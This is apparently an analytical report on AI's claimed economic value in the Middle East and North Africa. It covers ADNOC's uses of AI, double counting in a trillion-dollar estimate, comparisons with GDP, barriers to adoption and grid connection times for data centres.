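Predicting failures is among the most established uses. Sensors on a pump or turbine record its vibration, temperature and pressure, and software learns their normal values. When the readings drift, it alerts an engineer, who can plan a repair before the machine breaks down. The World Economic Forum (2026) describes AI doing the same for whole structures, monitoring their condition and predicting how it will change. In November 2025, ADNOC signed three agreements with the American company Gecko Robotics. The National (2025) reports that these included a multi-year programme at ADNOC's gas business and the use of robots and AI to reduce downtime.

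Reservoir modelling helps companies find oil and decide how to extract it. Geologists send sound waves into the ground and map the rock from the echoes. Engineers then simulate how oil, gas and water will flow through it, and adjust the model until it reproduces the field's past production. AI can speed up both steps and let engineers compare far more possible wells before drilling one. ENERGYai, which ADNOC developed with Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi firms G42 and AIQ, uses AI agents for seismic analysis and reservoir modelling. BP has similar priorities. Its chief executive, Meg O'Neill, named work below ground and the running of facilities as the company's two main areas for AI, according to *ADNOC to become first energy company to deploy OpenAI’s Frontier technology* (Hancock, 2026).

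Leak detection and emissions tracking are more relevant to sustainability, the report's subject. Methane, the main component of natural gas, is invisible and warms the climate strongly. Software can search images from satellites, drones or infrared cameras for a plume and estimate which valve it came from. A company that fixes the leak can sell the gas, so this use can pay for itself. Leak detection won't be enough alone, however. The National (2024) noted that ADNOC's sustainability chief, Ibrahim Al Zubi, had written that cutting methane would require changes across the industry. Emissions tracking combines fuel records, flaring data and sensor readings into a running total, and ENERGYai also forecasts emissions. Managers still have to act on these figures to reduce emissions.

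### ADNOC's results so far

The clearest dollar figure for ADNOC comes from a trade site, AI in Arabia (2026), rather than from the World Economic Forum. The site credits the company's AI with $500 million in value from better drilling and maintenance. It also reports that RoboWell, a system that adjusts oil wells automatically, was running on over 300 wells, with efficiency gains of 5% and "up to 30% gas lift optimisation". Gas lift means pumping gas down a well to make the oil lighter so that it rises, and the 30% probably refers to the gas saved at the best wells. The site directs readers to an ADNOC release on RoboWell, so these figures are probably the company's own measurements.

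"Value" here could mean extra profit, avoided costs or the worth of additional oil, and the $500 million could cover one year or the whole period since the tools arrived. Outsiders would learn more from the results that AI in Arabia wants ADNOC to publish, including the production gain at each field and a comparison of forecast and actual emissions at named sites.

*Powering Possible 2026 report highlights contribution of AI to energy resilience* (Waters) describes a survey of energy leaders by ADNOC, its investment arm XRG and Microsoft, released in October 2026. It found that 63% expected their existing AI investments to cover or exceed their costs. The figure reflects expectations rather than measured returns, and the survey's sponsors either belong to a group promoting its own use of AI (ADNOC and XRG) or sell AI (Microsoft). It also combines investments that would break even with those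 that would earn more, although an investment that only covers its costs, including the cost of capital, adds nothing to a company's value.

ADNOC is still expanding its use of AI. On 2 November 2026, it agreed with OpenAI and G42 to use OpenAI's Frontier platform to build and manage AI agents. Hancock reports that ADNOC will apply the platform to oilfield development, well management and commercial operations. The agreement came almost three weeks after the Forum's report, so its results can't be part of the evidence for the $90 billion.

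### How a small gain becomes a large valuation

Investors value a company by its future profits. A common shortcut is to multiply one year's profit by a number called the multiple, which reflects how long investors expect profits to last and how risky those profits are. The same calculation can start from the discount rate, the yearly return investors require. If profits stay level forever, the company's value is its yearly profit divided by the discount rate, so a 10% rate gives a multiple of 10.

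AI could raise the value by either route, as this invented company shows:

| Case | Yearly profit | Discount rate | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100 million | 10% | $1,000 million |
| AI raises profit by 5% | $105 million | 10% | $1,050 million |
| AI makes the company less risky | $100 million | 9.5% | $1,053 million |

In the second row, $5 million a year becomes $50 million of value because the multiple includes decades of extra profit. This is correct if the gain lasts. If competitors buy the same software and the advantage disappears after five years, the extra profit is worth only $19 million today. A larger figure from an earlier Forum study also adds up decades of gains. TRENDS MENA's *AI can save trillions in energy transition* reports the study's finding that each 1% of additional efficiency in energy demand would be worth $1.3 trillion between 2020 and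 2050, which averages about $43 billion a year for the whole world.

To gain $90 billion in value, the region's energy companies would need $9 billion of extra yearly profit at a multiple of 10, or $15 billion at a multiple of 6. If ADNOC's $500 million is yearly profit that will last, it adds $5 billion in value at a multiple of 10, and the region needs 18 gains of that size. That is demanding but possible, since Saudi Aramco is much larger than ADNOC and could gain more. If the $500 million is a total over several years, multiplying it by 10 would be a mistake.

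The other route is a lower discount rate, which requires no extra profit. Saudi Aramco was worth $1.7 trillion when it went public in 2019. Lowering its discount rate from 10% to 9.5% would have raised that by about $90 billion, the whole regional figure. If the $90 billion does come from an ESG tool, the analysts may have used this route, reasoning that investors accept a lower return from a company with a better environmental record. But half a percentage point is a lot to expect from better reporting, because oil prices, taxes and war account for so much of the risk. ADNOC as a whole has no share price to compare with the result, because the state owns the parent company. Its listed subsidiaries, such as ADNOC Gas and ADNOC Drilling, would be easier to check.

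### Oil prices and climate scenarios

There is a good case for counting both kinds of gain. An owner whose power station survives a flood is richer than one whose station doesn't, but GDP largely misses this difference and counts the rebuilding as output. Lenders also care about these values. The UAE's central bank reported from its 2025 climate forum that climate factors increasingly matter for asset valuations and credit risk. A company that can show it is less exposed may borrow more cheaply. Insurance could provide a test of avoided losses. ADNOC has a $500 million partnership with RIQ, a reinsurance platform that uses AI to price cover for climate and operational risks. If premiums fell at the sites where ADNOC had acted on its risk assessments, but not at similar sites elsewhere, that would be much better evidence than a model's output.

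The main objection is that both figures depend on assumptions about oil prices and the climate, which can matter more than the software itself. If AI helps a company produce an extra 10,000 barrels a day at a cost of $10 each, and oil sells for $60, the company earns about $180 million more a year, which adds $1.8 billion of value at a multiple of 10. At $112, the price that MEED reported for Brent crude on 22 October 2026 after an attack on a Saudi oil field, the same software earns the company about $370 million a year and adds $3.7 billion, roughly twice as much.

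Prices had already been unstable all year. The World Economic Forum (2026) described the Iran war and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the Gulf's main sea route for oil, as possibly the largest disruption to oil supply ever. PwC (2026) found that buyers reassessed valuations in the Middle East in the first half of the year and became more selective. By early November, Hancock was reporting a 35% rise in Saudi Aramco's profits. A gain of a few per cent from AI would be very hard to detect among changes this large unless Aramco measured it at individual wells and plants.

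The climate assumptions can also push the two figures in opposite directions. If the world gives up oil quickly, more fields and refineries are at risk of stranding, so there are more losses to avoid, but energy companies are worth less, so a given percentage gain in their value is smaller. If the world goes on burning oil, the companies keep their value while physical damage grows. Combining the stranded assets from a fast transition with the company values from a slow one would add gains that can't both happen. Al Bayan gives one amount for each component, with no oil price or climate scenario, so readers can't rule out this error.

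## Adding the parts and comparing the total with GDP

The five amounts on Al Bayan's list add up to $1,010 billion. Even if each amount were accurate, the total would make sense only if they all measured the same kind of thing and no dollar was counted more than once. The sum exceeds $1 trillion by only $10 billion, so an overlap of about 1% is enough to bring it below $1 trillion.

### Costs added to benefits

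Two-thirds of the total, $670 billion, is money that banks, investors and project partners would spend, which is a cost. The other $340 billion is the benefit from assets and companies gaining value or avoiding losses. Someone deciding whether a project is worthwhile would subtract the cost from the benefit, but the trillion-dollar total is the sum of the two.

Suppose a government spends $100 million on a sea wall that saves a port from $150 million of flood damage. The country is $50 million better off. If AI helped both to raise the money and to assess the flood risk, the wall could add $100 million to sustainable investment and $150 million to avoided losses, for a total of $250 million. A wall that did the same job for $140 million would raise the total to $290 million, though the country would gain only $10 million.

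Much of the investment also has to be paid back. A bank that lends a solar developer $200 million expects to be repaid with interest, so although both may gain from the loan, it doesn't make either of them $200 million richer.

The components also cover different periods. Banks and governments would commit their $570 billion over about five years, or $114 billion a year. A company's valuation can rise in a day, but it reflects profits that may arrive long after 2030. The avoided losses could lie decades ahead. If they come to $10 billion a year for 25 years, they are worth about $107 billion today at a discount rate of 8%, and the total drops to $867 billion before subtracting any overlaps. If Bain has already discounted the losses, the total doesn't need this reduction.

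The five amounts are better listed separately than added, because a total suggests that the region will end up a trillion dollars richer. Adding them does have some merit. Reaching net zero requires a lot of building, and governments can count the money raised for it within a few years, long before they know what the projects earn. A minister deciding whether AI deserves attention may want only an order of magnitude, though a list would serve that purpose just as well.

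### One project in several components

A hypothetical wind farm in Oman costs $500 million. A bank uses software to identify the developer early and lends it $350 million. A ministry uses AI to speed up the tender, so the whole $500 million counts as investment that the public sector enabled. The developer found its operator through a matching platform, which records a $500 million partnership. When the farm opens, investors value the energy company that owns it at $50 million more than before, after allowing for the farm's cost. These entries total $1.4 billion, although the farm cost $500 million and made its owner worth $50 million more.

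The two financing gaps are the best evidence that something like this has happened. The $675 billion gap in bank finance that Bashir and colleagues use seems to be part of the $830 billion gap, since Alkhulaif and colleagues count bank finance in theirs. If so, all other kinds of investment account for only $155 billion, so at least $215 billion of the $370 billion public-sector figure has to be bank finance.

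This doesn't prove that the $370 billion includes the $200 billion. The ministries' tools could bring in $215 billion from banks, and the banks' own tools a different $200 billion. But then AI would close 69% of the region's whole financing gap and at least 61% of the bank gap, and Bashir and colleagues expect it to close "up to 30%" of the bank gap. If 30% is the most that AI can do for bank finance, it adds about $200 billion there. Under that limit, closing the whole non-bank gap as well would bring the total to around $355 billion, slightly less than the $370 billion public-sector figure alone, so another $200 billion couldn't be added to that figure.

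The partnership projects probably overlap with the public-sector figure too. The uses of AI behind the $370 billion include matching investors with projects and identifying structures for public-private partnerships, according to Alkhulaif and colleagues. That closely describes SUSTAIN, the Saudi matching platform. A ministry runs SUSTAIN, and Algosair and colleagues write that it works by "mobilizing capital and partnerships" around national goals, so money raised through it is almost by definition investment that the public sector enables. Some of the $100 billion could still be separate, because SUSTAIN also serves universities and charities, and a partnership to protect a coral reef or train teachers wouldn't count towards a net-zero gap.

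The overlap between avoided losses and energy valuations is harder to judge. If a risk assessment leads an oil company to protect a refinery, and the expected damage falls by $11 million, well-informed investors should value the company at about $11 million more. The avoided loss and the higher valuation are then the same $11 million. But there is no overlap if the valuation rises because AI helps the company get more oil from its wells, or if the avoided losses are on hotels and homes. The overlap can't exceed $90 billion, the smaller of the two amounts.

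Bain's analysts may have corrected for all this, but a correction would normally reduce either the components or the total, and neither seems to have shrunk. The three amounts published separately earlier reappear unchanged, and "over $1 trillion" matches the plain sum. The analysts could also have prevented the components from overlapping from the start, for example by excluding from the $370 billion any loan that a bank would find with its own software. That would avoid double counting, but AI would still have to close 69% of the gap.

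Only the top total in this table comes from the Forum's release. The lower totals are illustrative calculations from Al Bayan's amounts, and each row includes the deductions made in the rows above it.

| Assumption | Further deduction | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | None | $1,010 billion |
| The bank finance is inside the public-sector figure | $200 billion | $810 billion |
| The partnership projects are inside it too | $100 billion | $710 billion |
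| The higher energy valuations also reflect the avoided losses | $90 billion | $620 billion |

The evidence best supports a total of about $810 billion. A figure nearer $710 billion is plausible, while $620 billion depends on a guess about the two components with the least published detail. Partial overlaps would give totals in between. If half of each possible overlap were real, the total would be $815 billion.

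Removing overlaps corrects only for double counting. The $620 billion is the sum of the public-sector investment and the avoided losses at their full published amounts, and both could be too high. All four totals also add costs to benefits and include deals that might have happened without AI.

### From invested capital to yearly income

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what a country produces in a year. To avoid counting the same output twice, statisticians include only what each producer adds. A baker who buys $40 of flour and sells $100 of bread adds $60. A new oven increases what the baker can produce in later years, but its price does not measure that increase.

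The same applies to the $570 billion of bank finance and public-sector investment. If the projects earn 8% a year, they will bring in about $46 billion a year once they are all running. That is 1.3% of the $3.57 trillion that PwC gives for the Middle East's GDP in 2025. At that rate, they would take twelve and a half years to earn $570 billion. If investors commit equal amounts each year from 2026 and every project starts earning the year after, the projects will have earned about $90 billion by the end of 2030. That schedule is optimistic for a power station.

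Profit is only part of what a project contributes to GDP. The wages of the people who run it count too, and statisticians don't subtract the wear on its equipment. Adding wages and wear to the $46 billion might raise it to roughly $70 billion.

Construction also adds to GDP while it lasts, which is the best argument for treating some of the trillion as growth. When a contractor builds a solar farm in Jordan, the work counts toward Jordan's GDP that year, but the imported panels do not. If half of the $570 billion were spent on imports, the rest would come to $57 billion a year for five years, or about 1.6% of GDP. The boost would be smaller if the same engineers and cement would otherwise have been used on another project, such as a hotel.

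The capital also has other uses. A Gulf state fund that puts $1 billion into a wind farm could have bought American shares instead. If the shares would have earned 5% a year and the wind farm earns 8%, the fund gains the difference of 3%, or $30 million a year. For the whole $570 billion, a 3% gain is about $17 billion a year. Where foreign investors provide the money, the local economy gets the output, but some of the profit goes abroad.

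An 8% return can also convert all five components into a rough common unit, annual income. The conversion works for surviving assets because they continue to earn, and for company valuations because they are estimates of future profits. The full $1,010 billion becomes about $81 billion a year, and $620 billion becomes about $50 billion. These amounts are between 1.4% and 2.3% of the Middle East's GDP. They are still generous, because they assume that AI caused every investment and that Bain has already discounted the avoided losses. Even so, $50 billion a year would be an impressive result for software used only in climate action and sustainable finance.

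### Estimates that measure GDP

PwC's *The Middle East's time to lead is now* sets out three possible futures for the region in 2035, with GDP $232 billion higher in the best than in the worst. In the best case, AI spreads widely and governments act decisively on the climate. PwC's *Value in motion* puts GDP in that case at $4.68 trillion. PwC's baseline, which allows for climate damage, is $4.57 trillion.

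PwC estimates that AI alone could raise GDP by up to 8.3% over the decade if adoption is "widespread, responsible and focused on productivity gains". An 8.3% increase on 2025 GDP would be about $300 billion a year by 2035.

The $232 billion is the difference between the best case and a very bad one, and climate policy accounts for part of it, so the figure is not a measure of AI's contribution alone. Compared with the baseline, the best case adds only about $110 billion.

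That is much less than the $300 billion from AI. Baseline growth over the decade is 27.9%, and another 8.3 percentage points would make it 36.2%, but growth in the best case is only about 31%. Something else in that scenario may lower growth by around five points, such as the cost of cutting emissions or lower oil sales as the world turns to clean energy. Alternatively, the baseline may already include some of the gain from AI.

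An older estimate of $320 billion by 2030 still circulates. Oxford Business Group's *The competitive edge* attributes it to a report that the Economist Intelligence Unit and Google published in June 2022, and calls it additional "economic growth". *AI could significantly boost MENA growth, study says* credits Economist Impact, a sister organisation of the Economist Intelligence Unit, and describes the $320 billion as a benefit the region would "accrue". This wording could mean extra output in 2030 alone or a total over several years. The report focused on the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Egypt and Kuwait. It came out five months before ChatGPT, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

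In the same article as the $370 billion figure, Alkhulaif and colleagues cite estimates that generative AI (software that produces text, images or code) could raise global GDP by 7% over ten years. If the Middle East's GDP rose by the same percentage, the region would gain about $250 billion a year, not far from PwC's figure.

| Estimate | Quantity | Area | Date | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
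| Over $1 trillion (Al Bayan) | Investment, avoided losses, valuations and projects | MENA | By 2030 | No baseline given |
| Up to 8.3%, or about $300 billion (PwC) | Yearly GDP | Middle East | 2035 | The same economy without the AI boost |
| $232 billion (PwC) | Yearly GDP | Middle East | 2035 | The worst of three scenarios |
| $320 billion (Oxford Business Group) | Economic growth | MENA, with a focus on five countries | By 2030 | No baseline given |
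| 7% (Alkhulaif and colleagues) | Yearly GDP | World | Over ten years | No baseline given |

PwC's estimate for AI can be adjusted to match the Forum's dates more closely. If the boost to output grows by the same amount each year, from zero in 2025 to $300 billion a year in 2035, it reaches about $150 billion in 2030. The extra output from 2026 to 2030 adds up to around $440 billion. Adoption usually starts more slowly than this, so the true total would probably be lower.

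The Forum's estimate is more than twice that, although it covers only two fields and PwC's covers the whole economy. If both measured output, at least one would have to be badly wrong. But converted into income, the Forum's estimate is $50 billion to $81 billion a year, or roughly a sixth to a quarter of what PwC expects from AI in 2035. Finance and energy are large parts of the region's economy, so a share of that size is believable. The comparison is rough, because PwC's definition of the Middle East may exclude much of North Africa and its scenarios predate the Iran war.

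### Why "economic growth" is the wrong description

Growth is the rise in output from one year to the next, and none of the five components is an amount of yearly output. News stories have blurred this difference. The photo caption on Christou's article calls AI a potential "major asset for the region's economic growth by 2030", and ABC Color's story describes AI as "generating" value, which suggests production more than fundraising.

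The sum of $1,010 billion is 28% of the Middle East's GDP in 2025. In PwC's baseline, the region's economy grows by almost exactly that much over ten years, from all causes. If the estimate is read as growth, AI in climate action and sustainable finance would have to produce a decade's worth of growth by 2030.

PwC's own figures have led to a similar confusion. A PwC article goes straight from AI's 8.3 percentage points to a "potential leap" in GDP from $3.57 trillion to $4.68 trillion, which it calls "over a trillion dollars of new growth". The rise is $1.11 trillion, but the baseline already accounts for about $1 trillion of it. Readers who see both this figure and the Forum's could think they confirm each other, although they have almost nothing in common except their size.

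In *AI can add billions of dollars to Middle East economies*, Varghese likewise wrote in Gulf News that the region could unlock "a staggering $232 billion in additional economic value". Most people would understand "additional" to mean more than the region can otherwise expect, but on PwC's figures that amount is closer to $110 billion.

The mistake could be expensive for a government that plans by these numbers. If the region's finance ministries took the trillion to be extra yearly GDP and collected 15% of output in tax, they would expect about $150 billion more revenue a year. A yearly income of $50 billion to $81 billion would bring them only $7.5 billion to $12 billion a year across the whole region, mostly after 2030.

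## Measuring how widely AI is used and how soon it could spread

The trillion-dollar estimate assumes that organisations apply AI on a large scale, which most in the region don't yet do. The release included a survey of chief sustainability officers, who oversee an organisation's environmental and social performance. Al Bayan reports that 89% of them rate AI's potential to support sustainability goals as high or very high, but only 40% to 55% describe its applications as piloted or scaled.

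### What the survey measures

"Piloted or scaled" includes both a bank where six people try a program for two months and one where every loan officer uses it daily. If one in four organisations in this combined group had scaled their applications, only 10% to 14% of all respondents would be using AI at scale. If it were one in ten, the share would be about 5%. The projected $1 trillion depends on the share using AI at scale, because a trial with six users generates little money.

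Bain & Company sorted answers about AI use differently in another survey, which covered 400 executives in eight markets for *The Visionary CEO's Guide to Sustainability*. Almost 80% saw high or very high opportunity for AI in their sustainability work, and more than 50% were "still in the initial stages of piloting and exploring" it. A company running its first trial would count as a beginner in that survey, but in the MENA survey it is grouped with companies that use AI everywhere.

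Al Bayan doesn't give the MENA survey's sample size, list of countries or question wording. Without the sample size, it's unclear how precise the 89% result is. It could come from 25 of 28 officers choosing "high" or "very high", in which case the true share among all such officers could easily be anywhere from 73% to 96%. With 400 randomly chosen respondents, the range would be about 86% to 92%. A month earlier, the World Economic Forum announced a global study of the same profession in *Chief Sustainability Officers Say Commercial Momentum Will Drive Climate Progress* (2026), but that is a separate publication, so its sample can't be used to fill in the missing details.

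The choice of respondents probably makes adoption look higher than it is. Only fairly large organisations employ a chief sustainability officer, and those that do are more likely than most to have tried AI for this purpose. A family-owned factory in Amman or a bakery in Manama wouldn't be in the sample. There is also some undercounting, because a sustainability officer may not know that the engineers already use AI to save fuel.

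The survey also helps test an assumption behind the $200 billion for bank finance. Bashir and colleagues assume "90-98% growth in adoption rates", which could mean that adoption nearly doubles. If it started at 40% to 55%, it would end between 76% and 109%, the top of which is impossible, so they must have started lower or meant something else. If they started from lenders with 10% of the market, adoption would reach about 20%, and the lenders making up that 20% would have to supply the whole additional $200 billion. If the market otherwise stayed at its 2025 level of $35.1 billion a year, those lenders would be providing between six and seven times as much sustainable finance as before.

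### The Gulf and the rest of the region

All four institutions with prototypes are in Gulf states, where conditions for adoption are unusually good. *The Gulf can be a leader in global AI* (Goodman, 2025) describes governments there as investing heavily in AI. Abu Dhabi's government wants to become "AI-native", using AI throughout its administration. A rich government with a small population can buy the software for every department, train the staff and order them to use it.

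Egypt, Morocco and Jordan have plenty of software engineers and sell computing and call-centre services abroad, but paying for AI is a harder problem. A subscription priced in dollars costs about the same in Cairo as in Dubai, while income per head in Egypt is less than a tenth of that in the UAE. A fall in the Egyptian pound also immediately raises the software's price in local currency. Iraq has large oil revenues, but much of its economy runs on cash and paper, so there is less digital data for AI to use. In Yemen, Syria and Libya, rebuilding basic services is a higher priority than adopting AI.

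A single adoption rate for MENA would hide the differences between countries, and it would depend on how analysts weighted them. Suppose that 60% of organisations in the Gulf use AI and 15% elsewhere do. Weighting by population gives 21%, because the Gulf has about an eighth of the region's people. If the Gulf produces 55% of the region's output, weighting by output gives 40%. The output-weighted average is more useful for predicting where investment will go, since the Gulf has most of the money, while the population-weighted average is better for judging whether AI will help most people in the region.

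The World Bank's advice also suggests that use is uneven. In its Gulf economic update of December 2025, the Bank recommended helping small and medium-sized firms adopt AI and called regional cooperation on digital infrastructure "critical", The National reports. The recommendation doesn't measure use, but the Bank would have little reason to ask governments to help these firms if most of them already used AI well.

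Successful cases from elsewhere show that organisations can get past the pilot stage. Arab News' *WEF report spotlights real-world AI adoption across industries* (2026) describes a study by the Forum and the consultancy Accenture of companies in more than 30 countries and 20 industries. The Forum chose companies whose AI had already moved beyond pilots and produced measurable results. They are useful examples for managers to copy, but the study can't show how often pilots fail because it includes only successes.

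### What slows adoption

The first barrier is a lack of data, and the prototypes' designs show how serious it is. First Abu Dhabi Bank's tool works best on firms that publish a lot, and small firms publish very little. Bahrain's questionnaire and the profiles on SUSTAIN, the Saudi matching platform, collect data that those tools would otherwise lack. A bank in Morocco or Iraq could copy the software in a week, but it would still have to gather the information, and someone would have to keep it up to date.

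An organisation also needs engineers to connect the software to its records and ordinary staff who can tell a good answer from a bad one. The second group is larger and easier to overlook. Loan officers who can't judge the software's leads may waste time on poor ones or ignore the tool altogether. The World Bank recommends retraining programmes mainly to soften AI's effect on jobs, but they would also help build these skills. The region can build on women's participation in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, which is above the global average, according to The National.

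Some uses of AI are harder in Arabic, because developers train most large models on far more English and because people across the region speak dialects that differ from the formal Arabic of contracts and newspapers. A model may summarise a Saudi regulation well and still misunderstand a voice message from a shopkeeper in Casablanca. Developers in Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia have built models specifically for Arabic, including Jais and ALLaM. The language problem is probably smallest for the uses in the Bain report, since large companies in the Gulf do much of their business in English and many Moroccan firms use French. It matters more for a questionnaire that thousands of small firms have to answer.

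Procurement, the process of choosing and buying things, often takes longer than writing the software. A pilot can run on a small budget with a few volunteers. Before a ministry uses the same tool everywhere, it usually has to hold a tender, check the supplier's security, agree on who owns the data and find money in next year's budget. Algosair and colleagues describe eight weeks of development for SUSTAIN, but the launch was still to come in May 2026. Some of the extra time may have gone on improving the software.

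Regulation can slow adoption or speed it up. Goodman says the Gulf needs supportive rules, among other things, to benefit fully from AI, and Al Bayan's account of the two reports also calls for better regulation and governance. A cautious bank will not use AI for real loans until it knows whether its regulator will accept credit decisions that software helped to make, and who is responsible if a decision is wrong. The rules also differ by country, so a company that satisfies the regulator in Bahrain may have to start again in Egypt. The World Bank's proposal for a unified digital market would reduce this repetition, but agreeing on one could take years.

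All five barriers are lower for a large Gulf company than for a small firm in Jordan. Adoption could therefore spread quickly among the richest companies but hardly reach small firms. AI has the best chance of creating new investment in those small firms, as explained in the case for better matching and data.

### First jobs for young people

The trillion-dollar estimate leaves out the entry-level jobs that Natalie Pierce of the Forum's Global Shapers called for at the Dubai meetings. She told Awienat that the 65 young leaders attending were "cautiously optimistic" and wanted "a seat at the table". They have reason for caution, since the World Economic Forum (2024) described youth unemployment in MENA as the highest in the world.

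TradeArabia's *AI leads the forces reshaping jobs, says WEF report* (2026) gives the Forum's latest global forecast, published in December, in which AI creates about 19 million jobs and displaces about 18 million. The net gain of one million shows little about who will get the new jobs. If a company replaces ten trainees with software and hires eleven experienced engineers, employment rises by one even though ten young people have lost entry-level jobs.

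First Abu Dhabi Bank's prototype does work that banks often give to junior staff, such as searching the news for possible clients. The 50,000 jobs in the bank's projection are outside the bank, so the projection doesn't cover what happens to its trainees. A bank that stops hiring trainees saves their wages at once, but five years later it may be short of experienced bankers who can judge whether the software's leads are good.

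This would affect countries differently. Egypt has many young people looking for work each year and depends more on private employers to hire them, while Gulf governments can afford to create public jobs for many of their citizens. One remedy is to keep the junior posts but have trainees check the software's leads and call the clients, with an experienced colleague reviewing the result. That reduces the immediate saving but builds the skills that wider adoption requires.

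### What a one-year delay would do

A delay can greatly reduce the total reached by a deadline. The example below uses the $370 billion that the public sector is supposed to enable. The schedules are invented because the Forum's articles don't divide the amount by year.

In the first schedule, 10% of the money arrives in 2027, 20% in 2028, 30% in 2029 and 40% in 2030. If every payment is delayed by one year, the last 40% arrives in 2031, and the total by 2030 falls from $370 billion to $222 billion.

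| Share arriving in 2027, 2028, 2029 and 2030 | On time | One year late | Two years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% | $370 billion | $222 billion | $111 billion |
| 25% each year | $370 billion | $278 billion | $185 billion |
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | $370 billion | $333 billion | $259 billion |

The first schedule is the most realistic of the three, because organisations have to adopt the tools before the tools can bring in money, and large projects take time to arrange. The tools are still prototypes, so a government that counts on receiving much of the money in 2027 is taking a considerable risk.

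The economic harm from the delay is much smaller than the $148 billion that disappears from the 2030 total in the first schedule, because the money is still invested and the projects start earning a year later. At a return of 8%, the region loses one year's income on $370 billion, or about $30 billion. The harm would be greater if investors put their money elsewhere during the delay. But a ministry that waits a year may buy better software for less, and the wait will have been worthwhile if the improvement brings in enough extra projects.

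### How much better models could help

AI has become much better since the pilots. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* to test whether AI agents can complete real paid freelance projects. A project counts as a success when judges find the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent then succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%.

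The article on First Abu Dhabi Bank's tool appeared in the same month as the 2.5% result, so the bank built its prototype with older models. The Baker Institute (2026), a research centre in Houston, dates an important change to early 2026, when AI agents moved beyond single prompts to much longer tasks and began to match human programmers. Besides finding a possible client, a newer agent could read the client's accounts, compare ways of financing the project and draft a proposal. In Bahrain, an agent could work through a bakery's electricity bills and prepare its green loan application, which would be much more useful to the owner than a score.

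Better models also lower some of the barriers to adoption. They can extract figures from scanned documents and write code to connect old databases, so an organisation can work with messier data and fewer engineers. That could help Egypt or Iraq more than the UAE, because the UAE can already afford the engineers. Small firms could gain the most, since their owners can start using a new agent the same day without anyone else's approval.

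There is a good argument that projections from 2025 are too low. But the $370 billion from Alkhulaif and colleagues and the $200 billion from Bashir and colleagues did not change between 2025 and October 2026. If they depended closely on what AI can do, a year of such rapid progress should have changed them. This is further evidence that the analysts based them on shares of a financing gap.

Large organisations' own processes now limit what they gain from AI more often than the technology does. Suppose a loan for a solar plant takes ten months to arrange, with two months of research and paperwork and eight of negotiation, permits and approvals. If an agent does the research and paperwork in a week, the loan takes a little over eight months, about 18% less. A model twice as fast would save only a few more days. To save much more, the bank and the ministry would have to change how they negotiate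 and approve projects. Zawya's *AI is ready, but companies are not* describes a similar problem, with a growing gap between what organisations want from AI and their ability to turn it into business results.

Capability still matters. The best agent scored 41.3%, falling short on more than half of the test projects, and a bank can't let software with that record commit $200 million by itself. Somebody has to check the work, which takes time. As models become more reliable, organisations will be able to check less and hand over longer tasks, which will keep making adoption more attractive. But a ministry that hasn't decided who may approve an agent's work will gain little from a better agent.

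## Judging how fast data centres can be connected to the grid

A ministry can run an AI agent on computers outside its own country. The prototypes behind the trillion-dollar estimate also need little computing power. Suppose Bahrain's tool used one kilowatt-hour to write each firm's report, far more than a language model normally needs for a few pages. Scoring all 85,700 small-firm registrations would then take about 86 megawatt-hours, less than a 100-megawatt data centre uses in an hour.

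Use across the whole region would take more power, but not gigawatts. If a thousand banks, ministries and energy companies each kept ten AI servers busy day and night, at about 10 kilowatts a server, they would draw 100 MW. Property consultancy Knight Frank's *Data Centres Global Forecast Report* puts the Middle East's working capacity in 2025 at 1,195 MW, about twelve times as much. Oil companies' seismic analysis and reservoir simulations could add a good deal to the 100 MW. Even so, the five components could probably reach their full amounts without any of the giant campuses now planned in the Gulf.

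### Reasons to compute at home

The law is the most solid reason to build locally, because data-residency rules in some countries forbid banks or ministries to send certain records abroad. *Risks and Opportunities in Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets* (Aykut, Jung and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, lists these rules among the policies that attract data centres. But a country's banks could comply by using a few megawatts of capacity in an ordinary local data centre.

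Control is another reason to build data centres locally. Jabbour (2026), the World Economic Forum's deputy head for the region, argues that governments should treat computing as a basic national utility because industry now depends on AI. A foreign supplier can raise its prices, and its government can order it to stop serving a country. A local data centre removes only part of this risk, since the chips and often the operator are still foreign. It can also be attacked. Iranian drones struck Amazon's sites in the UAE and Bahrain in March 2026.

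Response time matters less than people often assume. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200,000 km a second, so a round trip between Dubai and Frankfurt, nearly 5,000 km apart, takes about 50 milliseconds at best and perhaps twice that in practice. A banker who waits ten seconds for a report won't notice the extra delay. It could spoil a spoken conversation with an AI assistant or make software too slow to control machinery, though a factory would usually keep such software on site.

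The largest data centre plans depend on exporting computing. In the BCG paper *AI Data Centers*, Werlé, Hamady and colleagues (2025) point out that more than 3 billion people live within 2,000 miles of the Gulf, and that data centres there could serve them for work that doesn't need a fast response. But if Abu Dhabi can serve users in Europe, European data centres can also serve users in Amman, which is a reason to think that the $1 trillion gain doesn't depend on local sites.

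Rajit Nanda, who heads the Saudi developer DataVolt, expects Saudi Arabia to be one of the world's largest exporters of computing within eight to ten years, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia bets on exporting computing, AI to the world* (2026). He has a commercial interest in this forecast, and his date falls well after 2030. Foreign investors have been slower to commit. Aykut and colleagues report that foreign investors announced about $29 billion of data centre projects in the Middle East between 2016 and September 2025, while companies from the UAE alone announced $75 billion of projects abroad in the same period, mostly in Western Europe and North America. These figures exclude what Gulf states spend at home.

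### From application to live power

Grid connection time runs from a site's application for power to the date the grid can supply it. For example, the developer of a hypothetical 200 MW data centre outside Riyadh would apply to the grid company, stating the site's location, its peak demand and the date each block of computers will start. Many grid companies also ask for a deposit and proof that the developer controls the land.

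Engineers then add the site to a computer model of the grid. They test whether any line or transformer would overload on the hottest evening of the year, even with the most important nearby line out of service. If an earlier applicant withdraws, the spare capacity changes and the engineers may have to repeat the study, which in a crowded queue can delay everyone behind that applicant.

The study lists what the grid needs, typically a new substation and a line to reach it. The substation's transformers lower the voltage to a level the site can use. After the grid company and the developer agree on who pays, the equipment is ordered. In *Data's explosive growth forces reckoning across global energy markets*, Khattak cites the research firm Rystad Energy for an average wait of 2.5 years for a high-voltage transformer and up to four years for a large one.

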